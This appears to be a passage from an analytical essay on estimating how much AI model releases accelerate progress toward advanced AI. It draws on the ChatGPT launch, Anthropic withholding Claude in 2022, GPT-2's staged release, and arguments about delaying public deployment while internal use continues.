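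Tests for a break in the trend can also miss the effect of a release because they mostly look for a lasting change in slope. A release that gains the field two weeks and then stops mattering shifts the trend line two weeks earlier without making it steeper. Size matters as well, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) counts an acceleration only if the pace at least doubles. It estimates that the pace after April 2024 was 1.95 times the pace before, so the largest acceleration in the recent history of AI narrowly failed to qualify.

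One way to check a test for a release's effect is to run it on months without milestones. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a study of how the public responds to AI innovation, compared four months of 2022 that contained milestones, including the launches of Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT, with the other eight. The clearest break came in February, which was not a milestone month, and ChatGPT's month ranked 11th of 12. Another measure in the same study did peak around ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT obviously changed how the public responded to AI, so its low rank suggests that the test is unreliable and would also miss a smaller effect such as AutoGPT's.

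Narrower measures would be more sensitive. The best published OSWorld score rose from 22.0% to 38.1% between the releases of computer use and Operator, or about 2.4 percentage points every two weeks. But two scores from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and even if a release led to better desktop agents sooner, one would still have to estimate how much sooner that would lead to advanced AI.

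### What company records can show

Records from inside rival companies are better evidence because they bear directly on q. The useful ones are a project's start date, each version of its launch plan, its weekly staff and chip allocations, and any memo explaining a change. If OpenAI's agent team had doubled in November 2024 and a memo had mentioned Claude, that would be stronger evidence than any graph.

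Accounts of ChatGPT's launch suggest that fear of a competitor brought it forward by about three and a half months. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 its chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as fast as possible. Four people familiar with the matter described this to Reuters, whose account Inside Retail republished in June 2026. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* had earlier given a similar account, in which ChatGPT launched 13 days after the change of plan.

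The same records also show how an estimate can go wrong. OpenAI's executives had a second reason for launching early, to collect feedback that would improve GPT-4, and no memo shows how much each reason counted. Most of the detail comes from unnamed people, some of whom were describing the rivalry more than three years later, after it had become bitter. The launch was also an update to an existing chatbot built on an older model, so the change of plan got a product to the public sooner but did not necessarily make GPT-4 arrive any earlier.

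Evidence that labs reassigned research staff is rarer. According to the Reuters account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, redirected researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Such a reaction raises q because it changes what a leading laboratory works on. Amodei was reacting to o1, a strong model, in the same season as the release of computer use.

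This move took about a year and a half to become public, so the lack of reports of a similar reaction to computer use is weaker evidence against one than it looks.

### Forecasts that move on release day

Forecasts of advanced AI can move when a model comes out because forecasters have learned something about the timeline, even if the release didn't change it. So if they expect advanced AI a year sooner on the day after a release than they did on the day before, that doesn't show that the release sped it up by a year.

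Suppose forecasters think that reliable agents are equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and that AI will automate AI research in 2030 if agents are easy to build and in 2036 if they are hard. The probability-weighted average date is 2033. If a good demonstration raises the probability that agents are easy to build from 0.5 to 0.7, the average becomes 0.7 × 2030 + 0.3 × 2036 = 2031.8. The forecast is now 1.2 years earlier, although neither possible date has changed.

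Suppose the release also speeds up the field enough to bring both dates forward by 14 days. The forecast then moves by 452 days instead of 438. Only about 3% of that movement comes from the release's effect on progress, and nobody could work out that share from the forecast alone.

A release can shift forecasts and actual progress in opposite directions. If a released agent turns out worse than people expected, forecasters may push their dates back, while the attention it gets still speeds up the field slightly.

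A better method would be to ask forecasters, before the developer decides, for one date assuming it releases the agent now and another assuming it waits six months. But they may infer that an agent released now probably works fairly well, and give an earlier date for that reason alone. Showing them the agent's test results first would reduce this problem. They would still have to distinguish dates a few days apart in a forecast that is uncertain by years, so at best this method could detect effects of several months.

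### Claude in 2022

Decisions to withhold a model are the closest thing to an experiment, because the model exists and only its release is missing. In 2022, Anthropic kept the first Claude for research because Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* dates the end of Claude's training to that summer, about three months before ChatGPT came out. According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models was smaller.

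Anthropic withheld Claude, but a race began anyway. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected that withholding it was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". In 2026, according to NDTV, he gave the same reason for the decision and said it had lost Anthropic its lead in the market.

Three months is a biased estimate of the delay gained by withholding Claude, because OpenAI hurried in response to rumours about a chatbot the public had never seen. If OpenAI had kept to its plan for March 2023, the gap would have been more than six months. Anthropic's decision to build Claude therefore seems to have cancelled part of the delay it gained by withholding the model.

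If Claude had come out about 90 days before ChatGPT and caused the same excitement, the formula and Christiano's range for q × f give a rough estimate that advanced AI would have arrived 6 to 24 days sooner. This estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic was a start-up of about 50 people and little known to the public. But OpenAI might have responded even faster to a real product than it did to a rumour.

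This comparison only concerns the release. If Anthropic had never trained Claude, there would also have been no rumours about it, and ChatGPT might have launched with GPT-4. Someone who blames Anthropic for the race and someone who credits it with restraint can both be right, because they are comparing what happened with different hypothetical worlds.

### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI had tried something similar three years earlier, in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but published only a small version. The language model could write several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use the full version to produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

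Others did not wait for OpenAI to release the full GPT-2. In August, two graduate students from Brown University released their own copy of it. That autumn, NVIDIA published code for training a model with a design taken largely from GPT-2 and about 8 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the full GPT-2. NVIDIA didn't need OpenAI's weights because the paper described the design and the company had plenty of chips.

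The lead time for the weights was therefore about six months, and q among developers at the frontier was probably close to zero. The staged release kept the full model away from people who could not train one themselves, as intended. It is a poor test of what would have happened if OpenAI had also kept quiet, because OpenAI announced the model and published the paper on the first day. Its worry that the model was too risky to release also gave journalists an extra reason to write about it.

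In both cases the developer withheld the model, but the information still got out, through rumours about Claude and through OpenAI's own paper about GPT-2. A developer estimating q for a release should therefore exclude whatever its rivals would learn without the release.

### Delaying a release while development continues

Withholding a model also does little to slow the company that built it. *Beware delaying public deployment* (AI Futures Project, 2026) argues that companies should not delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began using the first version on 24 February 2026, and the public still had no access four months later. During that time the model could help build its successor.

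The post's main concern is the growing gap between what a company has and what outsiders know about. If the most important steps towards dangerous AI happen inside the company, a safety test just before public release comes too late. Delaying release for a long time also leaves governments and outside researchers studying out-of-date models, and gives the few people with access more power.

The post concedes that a public release lets other developers use the model for their research or train on its outputs, which makes advanced AI arrive sooner and shrinks the leader's advantage. It calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. It also suggests that a company might reduce the drawback by blocking the use of its model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do.

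The formula s × q × f counts only the release's effect on everyone else. Delaying the release might also speed up the developer a little, because chips that would have served customers can run experiments instead. Or it might slow the developer down if it loses revenue or useful feedback. For a leading company with a strong model, these effects on its own work could be larger than the effect on its rivals.

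The argument applies less well to weak agents. A desktop agent that fails six times in seven is of little use to its developer's staff either, so keeping it private doesn't give them a secret advantage. But the argument still holds in one respect, which is that the developer will work on the next version whether or not it releases this one. If Anthropic had kept computer use closed for six months, its researchers could have continued to train the agent, and the first version the public saw might have been much better.

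A delay to public release can affect development if it leads to something stricter. The post accepts that slowing public releases might make it easier to slow internal use later, and argues that people who hope for this should say so. In one case it mentions, US export controls on Claude Fable delayed the model's public release and may also have delayed Anthropic's internal use of it, but did not delay its development. An estimate for such a measure has to treat the dates of development, internal use and public release separately, because only a delay to one of the first two directly slows the leading company.
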